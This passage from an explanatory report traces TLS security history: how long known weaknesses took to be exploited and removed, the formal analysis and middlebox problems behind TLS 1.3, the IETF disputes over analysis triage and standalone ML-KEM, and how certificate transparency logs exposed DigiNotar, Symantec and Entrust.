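The attacks in the table all date from 2011 to 2017, even though the warnings date from 1995 to 2002. This suggests that the lags depended less on how hard each weakness was to exploit than on when capable people started looking. Techniques also carried over from one attack to the next. The most important part of BEAST was a way to make the victim's browser send data the attacker had chosen, and Duong and Rizzo used it again for CRIME a year later.

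### Repairs that failed

Security advisers recommended RC4 as a defence against BEAST because it was the only alternative to CBC for most websites in 2011, even though cryptographers had been publishing weaknesses in RC4 since 2001. Ristic (2013), in *RC4 in TLS is broken*, wrote that the testing service SSL Labs had adopted it "grudgingly". The network company F5 later also suggested RC4 as a defence against Lucky Thirteen.

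In March 2013, a month after Lucky Thirteen, researchers announced attacks on RC4 as used in TLS. *On the Security of RC4 in TLS and WPA* (AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2013) showed that RC4's output was not random enough to hide a message encrypted many times, such as a cookie or a password. The paper cited an analysis of 16 billion connections, about half of which used RC4.

This left website operators without a good option. The newer cipher suites in TLS 1.2 avoided both problems, but only 15.1% of 170,000 sites in a June 2013 survey supported TLS 1.2, and most major browsers did not. Ristic concluded that some visitors would be at risk whatever settings an operator chose.

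The IETF banned RC4 in February 2015. *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015) barred browsers from offering RC4 and servers from selecting it, even if that meant ending the connection. That month, 74.5% of about 150,000 surveyed sites still allowed RC4. In March, more than 30% of connections in another dataset used it.

By contrast, the IETF published a repair for the renegotiation flaw six months after its discovery, which is very fast by the standards of TLS. The flaw let an attacker send data to a server first and then have the server treat that data as part of a genuine user's session. Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa found it in August 2009, and Martin Rex found it independently that November in a discussion on the working group's mailing list. The repair, published in February 2010, was a mandatory extension that tied each new handshake to the previous one.

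But the repair fixed only part of the problem. TLS also lets two computers resume an earlier session with a shortened handshake, and in 2014 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues showed that combining resumption with renegotiation made the attack possible again. Their Triple Handshake attack completely broke client authentication, an optional feature that lets a server verify who is connecting. According to van der Merwe, no earlier analysis of TLS had fully covered how its different handshakes interact. The flaw was found through miTLS, a project to write a version of TLS with machine-checked security proofs. The project also uncovered FREAK, so better tools exposed more attacks before they led to a better standard.

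The designers of TLS 1.3 removed renegotiation. Salz and Aviram tell people who still run TLS 1.2 to turn renegotiation off or use the 2010 extension, and not to let a server change its certificate during a connection.

The advice that followed Logjam also created a problem. Logjam attacked Diffie-Hellman, a key exchange method in which each side contributes half of the key material. Many servers used the same few sets of mathematical parameters, so an attacker could do one very large calculation and then decrypt traffic from many of them with little further computation. Operators were therefore advised to generate their own parameters, but a browser has no practical way to check that unfamiliar parameters are safe, and TLS 1.2 gives it no way to request others. Aviram gives this as one reason why the July 2026 document prohibits the original form of Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.2, along with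 RSA key exchange. TLS 1.3 can still use that form of Diffie-Hellman safely.

### Did it take a working attack?

According to Van der Merwe, the TLS community repeatedly seemed "to need to see concrete working attacks" before it dealt with a weakness or adopted a safer design. Compression fits this pattern best. After Kelsey's warning, the working group published two versions of TLS with compression still in both, and people switched it off once CRIME appeared. Padding errors fit fairly well, since the group accepted a leak it thought harmless.

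MD5 is another example. This algorithm produces a short fingerprint of a message, which computers can sign instead of the whole message. In 2005, researchers published a way to find two messages with the same MD5 fingerprint. Yet three years later, TLS 1.2 allowed signatures based on MD5 alone, whereas earlier versions had combined it with a second algorithm. In 2016, an attack called SLOTH exploited that change.

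In other cases, the IETF changed the standard before the attack. It removed predictable starting values five years before BEAST, and export suites nine years before FREAK and Logjam.

The IETF also banned RC4 before anyone had a practical attack. Popov described the published attacks as "on the verge of becoming practically exploitable". Van der Merwe estimates that the best 2013 attack on cookies would have taken about 2,000 hours and generated many terabytes of traffic. Microsoft's description of RC4 attacks as practical in November 2013 therefore seems premature. The ban turned out to be well timed, because in August 2015 van der Merwe and two colleagues published an attack on passwords that needed between 67 million and 268 million encrypted copies of the password, compared with about 17 billion for the earlier attack on cookies.

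Still, the ban came about 14 years after the first serious warnings about RC4 and almost two years after the attacks on its use in TLS. Van der Merwe argues that the IETF could have started phasing it out much sooner.

RSA key exchange poses the opposite problem for the claim, because the method remained despite working attacks. Bleichenbacher published an attack at the outset and others repeatedly improved on it, but the IETF still took 28 years to prohibit the method in every version. Each time, repairing the servers seemed easier than removing a method that so many people used. A working attack was apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for removal.

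The claim is more accurate for the people who write and run the software than for the IETF. Van der Merwe applies it to a community larger than the working group. Servers accepted TLS 1.0 long after the IETF had corrected its starting values, and browser makers were slow to add TLS 1.2. For these people, an attack changed how the risk of waiting compared with the effort of upgrading.

### What it would have cost to act sooner

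Some of the delay was reasonable, because fixing a weakness could break connections. The best measurement of this risk comes from Microsoft's *IE11 Automatically Makes Over 40% of the Web More Secure*, which reports on a 2013 study of five million websites, from when the company was deciding how its browser should treat RC4.

| Sites in Microsoft's study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used RC4 but could use something else | 1,932,500 | 38.65% |
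| Worked only with RC4 | 195,000 | 3.90% |
| Did not use RC4 | 2,872,500 | 57.45% |

Only about one in eleven sites that used RC4 needed it, but a browser that refused RC4 would have lost access to 195,000 sites in the sample. Microsoft compromised by having the browser try to connect without RC4 first, then retry with RC4 over TLS 1.0 or SSL 3.0 if that failed. The following year, POODLE exploited this kind of fallback to SSL 3.0, so the measure that kept these sites working exposed users to a different attack.

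Compatibility also complicated the response to BEAST. Microsoft released its repair in January 2012 with workarounds for customers whose systems stopped working properly. Microsoft's *Fixing the BEAST* explains how to turn the repair off on a server and advises those who do so to put RC4 first. Customers on Windows XP, Vista, Server 2003 or Server 2008 could not upgrade the protocol instead, because those systems did not support TLS 1.1 or 1.2.

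Van der Merwe does not blame the standards process for the export suites, because the IETF had already removed them. FREAK and Logjam were possible because almost all servers still supported TLS 1.0 and many people had left the weak suites enabled.

Van der Merwe would still like the TLS community to be much more conservative about known weaknesses, but acknowledges that this is hard. TLS runs on an enormous variety of systems, the developers of the main libraries were slow to write code for new versions, and server operators were slow to install it.

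Waiting was much easier to justify for some features than for others. In 2013, a ban on RC4 would have cut off some sites and pushed many others back to CBC, which researchers had just attacked. TLS compression was less common than compression by websites themselves, and connections work without it. The working group could probably have removed it from TLS 1.1 in 2006, six years before CRIME, with little disruption.

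## What was done differently for TLS 1.3?

For TLS 1.3, the working group asked researchers to attack the drafts and fixed the flaws they found before releasing the standard. Van der Merwe, who took part in the analysis, calls this process "design-break-fix-release". It began with draft 00 in April 2014 and ran through 28 revisions before publication in August 2018.

The group wanted to remove known weaknesses and shorten the handshake, partly because Google had built a faster protocol called QUIC. It also wanted to avoid an entirely new protocol, which would have needed new libraries and might have introduced new weaknesses.

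### What the group removed

The first few drafts dropped static RSA, static Diffie-Hellman, CBC, RC4 and compression. By draft 05, in March 2015, the group had also removed renegotiation. That left ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, in which both computers generate fresh key material for each connection, and encryption algorithms that also detect tampering. Drafts 08 and 09 dropped signatures based on MD5 and discouraged those based on SHA-1, another ageing algorithm. The group made these changes partly because of SLOTH and partly because researchers and practitioners pressed for them on the mailing list.

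The group also made the protocol easier to analyse. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys for the handshake and for the data that follows, which removed the overlap that had complicated proofs about older versions. In published analyses of draft 05, Benjamin Dowling's team showed that the keys from the handshake were safe to use for encrypting data, and Markulf Kohlweiss's team found that the separation made its proofs simpler.

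### What the analyses found

Researchers formally analyze protocols in two main ways. In a symbolic analysis, they assume that the encryption is unbreakable and use software to check whether an attacker who controls the network could defeat the protocol by replaying, redirecting or recombining messages. In a computational analysis, they prove that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its underlying algorithms. The computational approach is closer to real cryptography but usually harder to automate.

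Cremers, Horvat, van der Merwe and colleagues used a tool called Tamarin to do a symbolic analysis of draft 10, from October 2015. Tamarin can represent an unlimited number of computers and sessions, which was important because the Triple Handshake attack had combined several handshakes. The team wrote rules for what the client, the server and the attacker could do, then listed the properties that had to hold, such as the secrecy of the keys and the server's proof of its identity. Draft 10 satisfied these properties, though the proofs still took a lot of manual work, according to Team Mango's *TLS 1.3*, a summary written for a university seminar.

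The team then added a feature the working group was planning, which lets a server ask a client to prove its identity after the handshake. Together with session resumption, the feature would have let an attacker impersonate the client. The client's signature covered a summary of the handshake that left out the final messages, so it did not tie the client to one connection. According to Team Mango, the attack completely surprised the working group, which had apparently turned down an earlier proposal for the change that would have prevented it. Draft 11 introduced the feature with the fix two months later.

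Another team, led by Xinyu Li, used a computational model to analyse draft 10 at about the same time and found the draft secure. Van der Merwe presumes that the team missed the problem because the feature was not officially in the draft yet.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues found that draft 10 still allowed three kinds of downgrade, a problem that affected many more people. Draft 11 defended against downgrades by adding the fixed pattern to the server's random number and by making the final check value cover the whole handshake, even when the server had asked the browser to start again.

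The miTLS project extended this work from the design to the software, where proofs can rule out some programming errors that abstract models do not cover. Antoine Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues implemented and verified the part of draft 19 that encrypts records, added it to miTLS and showed that it worked with Chrome and Firefox.

Researchers also examined draft 18 with the automated tools ProVerif, for symbolic analysis, and CryptoVerif, for computational analysis. They confirmed the main security properties but described a way to replay "early data", which a returning client sends with its first message to save time. An attacker who records the message can send it again, which could be serious if it contains an instruction to transfer money. The draft had never claimed to prevent replays, and the working group responded by adding warnings. Team Mango calls early data arguably the most controversial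 part of the standard, because web developers now have to deal with a problem that TLS used to handle.

### Why the proofs kept going out of date

A proof applies to a particular set of messages and key calculations. If the working group changes what a signature covers or how the two computers calculate a key, someone has to check whether the proof still holds.

| Draft analysed | Analysis | Later change outside its scope |
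|---|---|---|
| 05 (March 2015) | Dowling's and Kohlweiss's teams | Draft 07 replaced the core of the handshake |
| 10 (October 2015) | Cremers and colleagues; Li's team | Draft 11 officially added client authentication after the handshake |
| 21 (July 2017) | Cremers and colleagues | Draft 22 disguised the handshake as TLS 1.2 |

The largest change was in draft 07, which the group based on OPTLS, a protocol by Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee. OPTLS came with its own security proof, but the group could not adopt the design unchanged because it assumed that servers had certificates for Diffie-Hellman keys, and hardly any did. The group considered having each server sign a long-term Diffie-Hellman key with its ordinary signing key, but an attacker who gained access to the signing key just once could then have impersonated the server for a long time. The group instead required a new signature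 in every handshake, which was somewhat slower.

Cremers and colleagues built on their draft 10 model to make a fuller one of draft 21. Many of the handshake modes met their goals, but they found another oddity in client authentication after the handshake. The client receives no confirmation that the server has accepted its certificate, so the client and server can differ on whether the client has been authenticated.

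Keeping up with the drafts took sustained effort from a few specialists. Workshops in February 2016, May 2016 and spring 2017 brought them together with the working group and the people writing the software. Van der Merwe observes that researchers could still publish in leading venues, although their papers now mostly reported that the protocol was secure. Academics therefore did not have to give up recognition to help a standards body.

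### Middleboxes that broke on the new version

None of this showed whether TLS 1.3 would work on real networks. Many connections pass through a middlebox, a device such as a firewall that inspects or alters traffic between client and server. Some middleboxes dropped connections that did not look like the TLS versions their makers had planned for. Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017 but had to turn it off again because Blue Coat's web proxies could not handle it.

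Users would have blamed the browser for failures that middleboxes caused, so browser makers and large websites spent much of 2017 testing small variations of the handshake to find one that got through. Draft 22, published that November, adopted the result. The browser already put the TLS 1.2 version number in the old version field. It now also sends a made-up session identifier, which the server repeats, and both computers send a message that had a function in TLS 1.2 but has none in TLS 1.3. To a middlebox, the exchange looks like two computers resuming a TLS 1.2 session.

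The IETF approved the standard in March 2018, eight months after draft 21. The middlebox problem probably accounts for most of those eight months and some of the time before draft 21.

To stop the same thing from happening again, David Benjamin of Google developed GREASE, short for "Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility". The IETF reserved values that will never have a meaning, and Chrome includes some of them at random in its opening messages. A correctly written server ignores them. A product that rejects unfamiliar values fails with Chrome straight away, so its manufacturer is likely to notice before selling it. GREASE can't repair devices already in use, and it protects only the parts of the handshake where browsers send such values.

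### The banks' objection

In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry group, asked the working group to reconsider the removal of RSA key exchange. Almost all of the financial group's members used TLS inside their own networks and relied on decrypting copies of the traffic to detect intruders, malware and data leaks. With RSA key exchange, a monitoring device that holds the server's private key can decrypt everything it records, which forward secrecy is designed to prevent.

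Kenneth Paterson, van der Merwe's thesis supervisor, replied, "My view concerning your request: no." He wrote that the aim was a more secure internet and that the request had come about a dozen drafts too late.

The working group did not bring RSA key exchange back. Supporters of monitoring later proposed other ways to allow it, including fixed Diffie-Hellman keys inside data centres, but the group did not adopt those either. In 2018, ETSI, a European standards body, published a separate variant of TLS that permits such monitoring.

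The banks had a real security need, and replacing their monitoring systems would have been expensive. But a TLS feature that let a bank decrypt recorded traffic would also let anyone who stole or demanded the key decrypt it, and an outsider could not easily tell which servers had enabled it. The banks could also keep using TLS 1.2 internally. The IETF did not prohibit RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 until July 2026, so they had almost ten years from Kennedy's message to prepare.

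### How well the design has held

In the eight years after TLS 1.2 came out, researchers published the renegotiation flaw, CRIME, Lucky Thirteen, the attacks on RC4, Triple Handshake, Logjam and SLOTH. They published no comparable attack on TLS 1.3's ordinary handshake between a browser and a website in its first eight years.

The best-known design flaw found in TLS 1.3 since its publication is Selfie, which Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019. Some devices identify each other with a secret key installed in advance instead of with certificates. If a device uses the same key as a client and as a server, an attacker can make it connect to itself instead of its partner without the device detecting the error. The existing proofs did not cover this case because they assumed that each computer sharing a key acted only as a client or only as a server. Browsers don't use shared keys installed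 in advance, so ordinary web traffic was not at risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) seems confident in the design of TLS 1.3. NIST (2026) announced in November that its revised guidelines would follow the latest TLS 1.3 specification and say that servers "may", rather than "should", support TLS 1.2. It also plans to update its advice on early data.

Eight years is still fairly short compared with older versions, where the median lag from first warning to practical attack was 16 years. But far more people have been looking for flaws in TLS 1.3 from the beginning, so a long quiet period is better evidence of security than it was in 1999.

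Removing features probably contributed more to this record than formal analysis did. By draft 05, the first version for which van der Merwe lists a published analysis, the group had dropped the features that account for most of the attacks on TLS 1.2. Salz and Aviram concede that a careful operator can still configure TLS 1.2 securely, which also supports this, since doing so largely means turning off what TLS 1.3 removed.

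Analysis mattered most for what the group added or redesigned. It caught the client authentication flaw and the downgrades before the standard was published, and without it TLS 1.3 might have had its own version of the renegotiation flaw. Earlier attacks and analyses had also shown the group what to remove, and the resulting smaller protocol was easier to prove things about.

### Checking changes after publication

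Once the standard was out, many of the researchers moved on, but people kept proposing extensions to it. In January 2024, the working group finished its last call, the final round of comments, on an extension that combines certificates with a key installed in advance. The extension had general support, but several participants objected that nobody had formally analysed it. The group had no policy on which changes needed analysis or how much analysis was enough.

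Two months later, one of the working group's chairs suggested a panel of volunteer experts (Connolly, 2024, *Proposal*). The panel would judge whether a proposed change needed new analysis and estimate how much work that would take, and the working group would then decide whether the change was worth it. Connolly noted that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much analysis it needs, because a small convenience may require an entirely new security model while a large change may fit the existing proofs.

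The working group set up the panel as the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT). According to the IETF's *TLS FATT*, a set of slides on the process, the team's membership is public, its discussions are private, and one member acts as the contact for each draft. The working group considers the team's advice but is not bound by it.

The results have been mixed. *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026) describes the experience of someone who carries out such analyses for the group. The extension that prompted the panel's creation eventually went through with a small change and no formal analysis. Another proposal would have let a computer prove during the handshake what software it was running. Analysis revealed vulnerabilities in it, and the IETF created a separate working group to deal with the problem.

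Sardar's main complaint is that a draft's authors can talk to the triage team, but other working group members, including those doing the analysis, have to go through the chairs. In one case the chairs passed on a request for a "Tamarin-like" tool as a request for Tamarin itself. Another draft seemed ready for its last call before anyone had announced a contact person. Sardar proposes a public mailing list for questions to the team, and asks authors to state what attackers they have in mind and what their extension should guarantee, so that analysts have something definite to prove.

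### The dispute over standalone ML-KEM

The hardest test of the new process has been a proposal for protecting against quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful one could break the Diffie-Hellman methods that TLS 1.3 uses, and an attacker can record traffic today to decrypt it later. In August 2024, NIST standardised ML-KEM, a replacement designed to resist such computers. A hybrid key exchange combines ML-KEM with elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, so an attacker has to break both, while a standalone exchange uses only ML-KEM.

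Hybrids were less contentious. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026), an IETF standard published in August, defines three of them. The dispute was over whether the IETF should also publish a document on the standalone version.

The case for publishing the draft is mostly practical. The IETF slides presenting it, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, describe a simpler key exchange that would help organisations that must follow the US National Security Agency's CNSA 2.0 requirements. Dukhovni (2026) adds in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the document would only provide a stable description of how to use standalone ML-KEM for people who choose it. The document would be "informational", and the IETF's registry would not mark the method as recommended.

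Opponents see little reason to give up the second layer of protection. In a post to the same mailing list, Lee (2026) wrote that a hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. The cryptographer Tanja Lange warned that readers would take any RFC as an endorsement, whatever its status in the registry. Daniel J. Bernstein, another cryptographer, appealed repeatedly and attacked the process in a series of blog posts, which had reached cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026) by mid-August. In an earlier post, he asks whether an attacker can "simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography".

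Sardar hoped formal analysis would end the argument and asked the chairs for a triage review. Nadim Kobeissi then produced an analysis independently. In a June 2026 message to the working group, Sardar endorsed another participant's summary of the results: key exchange with ML-KEM is secure in TLS 1.3, and a hybrid stays secure unless both components fail at once.

Both sides could accept these findings and still disagree. The same participant pointed out that if a quantum computer has already broken Diffie-Hellman, a hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM. Sardar replied that it is disputed whether such a computer would break every Diffie-Hellman key. A proof can establish what happens if ML-KEM fails, but not how likely that is or how buyers will interpret an RFC.

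The decision also depended on how the chairs judged consensus. After the first last call, in late 2025, the chairs' summary found no consensus to publish the document as it stood. They declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026, after a third. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, they declined to release any further analysis. Ivezic thinks the outcome was defensible but faults the chairs for giving a number without explaining it. On 30 July, the IESG's *Last Call* (2026) opened a final round of comments across the whole IETF. (The IESG is the committee that approves IETF documents.)

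In a message to the working group that June, Lee had called for a rule requiring formal analysis before the group recommends anything. Such a rule would have helped with the flaws in draft 10, where the question was whether an attack existed, but it would have helped much less here.

### Gutmann's criticism of the IETF

Peter Gutmann, a longtime critic of the IETF and the author of an earlier TLS extension, thinks the problems go well beyond one document. In his conference slides, *The Anatomy of a Dysfunctional Standards Body*, he argues that important decisions happen at in-person meetings that only large companies can easily afford. He puts the cost of sending one employee at about 10,000 Australian dollars. People on the mailing list are supposed to have the final say, but Gutmann says they often hear about decisions afterwards.

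The slides also portray the TLS working group as captured by web companies. Gutmann once asked people on the list who worked on embedded devices or industrial control systems to identify themselves, and got no reply in two weeks. This shows that such people were absent, but not whether the group had driven them away or they had never been interested.

One of Gutmann's examples concerns TLS 1.3. In 2016, Gutmann proposed a profile of TLS 1.2 with safe settings for equipment that stays in service for 10 to 20 years or more. The group asked to delay the proposal until TLS 1.3 was finished, then sent it to a separate publication track, where it was rejected because of the freeze on TLS 1.2. According to Gutmann, a co-author of the freeze document said the freeze did not apply.

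This account comes from an author whose draft failed, and the slides are openly polemical, but the complaint about representation is still plausible. The people designing TLS 1.3 came mostly from browser makers, which can replace an old version of TLS within months, while the owner of a power station may not be able to. The banks' late objection is also consistent with the complaint, although anyone can join the mailing list for free.

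Gutmann also counts 60 RFCs on TLS and 32 more in draft, which together run to just under 2,000 pages. TLS 1.3 began by removing features, but its design makes extensions easy to add, and each one can create an interaction that the original proofs did not cover. Gutmann proposes moving all decisions to mailing lists or online meetings and having the IETF review standards that nobody uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already reviews its standards every five years and is likely to propose withdrawing any that fewer than five countries use.

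## How long did it take to make certificates checkable?

Even a flawless protocol can deliver a customer's card number to a thief if a certificate authority has wrongly issued the thief a certificate for the shop's web address. The proofs about TLS 1.3 assume that certificates are issued correctly. Making certificates checkable took about as long as repairing the protocol. Chrome began requiring a public record of every new certificate in 2018, 23 years after SSL 2.0.

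Certificates are the part of TLS most similar to verification infrastructure for AI, because people who rely on a certificate authority's claims can't check those claims themselves.

| Date | Change | Years since SSL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Accountants' institutes publish WebTrust, an audit programme for certificate authorities | 5 |
| September 2011 | Browser makers drop DigiNotar after a break-in | 17 |
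| November 2011 | Certificate authorities and browser makers adopt baseline requirements | 17 |
| June 2013 | The IETF publishes a design for public certificate logs | 18 |
| January 2015 | Chrome requires logging for one class of certificate | 20 |
| 2018 | Chrome requires logging for all new certificates | 23 |
| October 2018 | Chrome finishes removing trust in Symantec's old certificates | 24 |
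| November 2024 | Google, Apple and Mozilla stop trusting new Entrust certificates | 30 |
| March 2026 | The maximum certificate lifetime falls to 200 days | 31 |

### From trust to audits

In the 1990s, each browser maker decided which certificate authorities its software would trust, and there were no common rules for those authorities. Audits came next, and common rules followed more slowly through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers. By 2008 the forum had guidelines for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, but it did not adopt baseline requirements for all website certificates until November 2011.

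Any certificate authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any website, so choosing a careful authority doesn't protect a website's owner from a careless one. By the early 2010s, browsers accepted certificates from several hundred organisations, and the security of every website depended on auditors judging all of them correctly.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority founded in 1998, had passed its audits. Accountants preparing an *Independent Auditors' Report* covering May 2007 to November 2008 examined management's own claim that the company followed its published practices and maintained effective controls. In November 2010, DigiNotar obtained a certificate of compliance with European standards, valid for three years and subject to yearly audits.

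Seven months later, an intruder broke into DigiNotar's network. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, dates the first breach to 17 June 2011. The intruder reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's staff found out on 19 July, when a routine automated test that had been out of order started working again and found certificates that were not in the company's records. They revoked the false certificates they could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month thought they had contained the problem.

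They had missed a certificate for Google's domains. For weeks, someone used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. A Gmail user exposed it on 28 August by posting on a support forum about a warning in Chrome, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Without that check, the user would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers did the same if they hadn't already. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

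The Dutch telecoms regulator concluded that DigiNotar had broken the standard for its certificates "on quite a few points", according to DShield's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*. Better auditors might have caught some of these violations, but even a good audit describes one company's controls at one point in time, and this intruder took only 23 days to get from the outer network to a working false certificate.

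Auditors also depend on the records of the company they audit. DigiNotar kept its log files on servers the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, so nobody could produce a reliable list of the certificates DigiNotar had issued, and even the genuine ones became suspect.

### How a public log exposes a false certificate

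*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed that certificate authorities send every certificate they issue to public logs. Anyone could read these logs, and their operators could not secretly delete entries.

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority signs a draft and sends it to one or more logs. Browsers reject the draft itself, but signing it is binding, so a wrongly issued draft counts as a wrongly issued certificate.
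2. The log server checks that the draft leads back to a known authority, so that there is someone to hold responsible. It returns a signed timestamp, which works as a receipt and commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a fixed period.
3. The authority embeds its receipts in the finished certificate. A browser that enforces logging rejects any certificate without valid receipts.
4. People who monitor the logs download each new entry and search for website names they are responsible for.
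5. A website owner who finds an unexpected certificate can ask the authority to revoke it. The owner can also show the entry to browser makers, and the authority cannot easily deny having issued it because the entry carries its signature.

Someone who obtains a false certificate must therefore either log it, which lets the real owner find it, or have it refused by browsers that enforce the rule.

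The log's operator might also be dishonest, so the design uses a structure called a Merkle tree to make changes detectable. Software runs each entry through a hash function, H, which produces a short fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and hashes them again until one is left. For a log with four certificates, *a* to *d*, the final value is:

H( H( H(*a*), H(*b*) ), H( H(*c*), H(*d*) ) )

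The operator signs this value, which would change if anyone altered or removed an old entry. To prove that *a* is in the log, the operator supplies H(*b*) and the combined fingerprint of *c* and *d*, and anyone can then recalculate the final value and compare it with the signed one. The proofs stay short as the log grows. For a log of a billion certificates, a proof needs about 30 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

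### Five years from design to requirement

Publishing the design did little by itself to get certificates logged, and logging became common mainly where Chrome required it. Chrome's requirement covered extended validation certificates issued after 1 January 2015. In April 2017, Amann, Gasser and colleagues tried to connect to 193 million domains for *Mission Accomplished?* and collected 11.7 million certificates. More than 99% of the extended validation certificates came with log receipts, compared with under 7.5% of all certificates.

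Symantec's brands had issued 67% of the 7.5% of certificates with embedded receipts, probably because Google had ordered Symantec to log everything after earlier failures. Certificates with receipts from all other authorities made up only about 2.4% of the total. Receipts were more common when measured by traffic. About 30% of connections at the University of California, Berkeley included them, because Google and a few other heavily visited sites supplied them.

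Chrome extended the requirement to all newly issued certificates in 2018, five years after the design came out and seven years after the DigiNotar break-in. In June 2026, Helme found embedded receipts on 657,853 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded to the crawl, or 80%. The crawler recorded only 658,294 certificates, so nearly every site that presented a certificate had one with receipts.

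The logs also seem to have been reliable. Amann and colleagues looked up the certificates they had collected with valid embedded receipts and found every one in the expected logs. One other certificate, from the Norwegian authority Buypass, contained receipts that belonged to a different certificate. Buypass learned of the error from the researchers and replaced the certificate.

### Symantec and Entrust lose the browsers' trust

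Google used the public logs to catch a major certificate authority within their first year of compulsory use. SecurityWeek reported that in September 2015 Google learned that Thawte, owned by Symantec, had signed a draft certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said that its staff had made the draft for testing and that it had put nobody at risk.

Symantec then admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates for the domains of five organisations without their knowledge. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reports that the company found several more using the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and found another 164. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice back to April 2009, so it had continued for more than six years without any audit stopping it.

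Google did not remove Symantec at that point. The events that ended its trust in Symantec began on 19 January 2017, when a post on a public Mozilla newsgroup identified another set of questionable certificates. The investigation showed that Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations.

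Symantec was much harder to drop than DigiNotar because it was one of the largest certificate authorities, and removing it overnight would have broken many websites. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out a gradual removal. From April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and from October 2018 it would reject nearly all the rest. The process took 21 months from the newsgroup post. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert rather than rebuild it.

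Entrust's removal was even gentler. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, all documented in public incident reports. It does not mention a break-in or harm to users. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates on 12 November 2024, four and a half months after the announcement, and continued to accept older ones until they expired. DigiCert, a competitor, reports that Apple and Mozilla set cut-off dates later that month.

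Chrome used the timestamps in the log receipts to tell old certificates from new ones. The logs set those timestamps, so Entrust could not have avoided the ban by backdating certificates.

In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blames a misreading of the forum's requirements and describes the errors that followed as unrelated to security. That may be true of each error, but Google's argument was about the pattern. A company that repeatedly fails to fix minor faults in public view gives browser makers little reason to trust it to fix serious ones.

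### Why this worked better than audits

The evidence was public and signed by the certificate authority itself, so nobody had to rely on Symantec's account of its own actions. The people who reported problems in these cases included a Gmail user, Google's staff and a newsgroup poster, and none of them needed permission from the company they were checking.

Evidence alone did not bring quick action, though. Chrome kept trusting Symantec's certificates for three years after the google.com incident, and Entrust's failures had been public for years before Google acted. Browser makers could end a certificate authority's business without a court or a regulator, and they could do this to a large company once they had found a way to do it in stages. Action was also easier because website owners could buy an equivalent certificate from a rival.

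This arrangement gives a few companies a lot of power. Google makes the most important browser in this history, has run several of the largest logs, and is now a certificate authority. Its certificates were on 203,436 of the sites in Helme's crawl, second only to Let's Encrypt, which issues free automated certificates. Google therefore helps decide which of its competitors can stay in business. Outsiders could inspect the evidence against Symantec and Entrust, which is some protection against abuse of that position.

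Browser makers still require regular audits, and they need them, because a log contains only certificates.

### What the logs still miss

The logs don't prevent or identify false certificates. Laurie and colleagues state that detection depends on website owners and other interested people checking the entries. Google does this routinely. The owner of a small shoe shop may never have heard of the logs, and a false certificate for the shop could go unnoticed there until it expired. An attacker can also use a certificate during the short delay between a log receiving it and publishing it, when nobody else can see it.

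A log entry doesn't show how carefully the authority checked the applicant's identity, or whether its servers are secure. DigiNotar's poor security would not have appeared in any log, and Symantec's weak supervision of its partners emerged only when people asked about the certificates. A log also can't show that someone has stolen a genuine website's private key.

Two other gaps concern who does the checking. Logging protects only people whose software requires receipts, and in 2017 Chrome was the only popular browser that did. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different people. Anyone who compares the signed values can prove this, but in 2013 Laurie and colleagues left the method for sharing those values to a later document.

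Public logs also reveal the names of servers that some website owners might prefer to keep private. Symantec offered these customers a log that omitted the first part of each name. Amann and colleagues found 129 certificates in it, but 87 of them were also in Google's logs with the full server names.

### Shorter lifetimes as a substitute for revocation

Once someone has spotted a false certificate, browsers still have to stop accepting it. Traditionally, the authority cancels, or revokes, the certificate, and browsers check its status. This method can miss false certificates that the authority doesn't know about. DigiNotar's status service, for example, rejected only certificates that the company knew to be bad, until Fox-IT had it changed on 1 September 2011 to accept only those known to be good.

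The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes revocation as generally unreliable. Certificate authorities have always had to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, but they do not consistently meet that deadline. Checking whether a certificate has been revoked can also slow web pages and raise privacy concerns. Browsers reliably enforce expiry dates, which require no further action from the authority.

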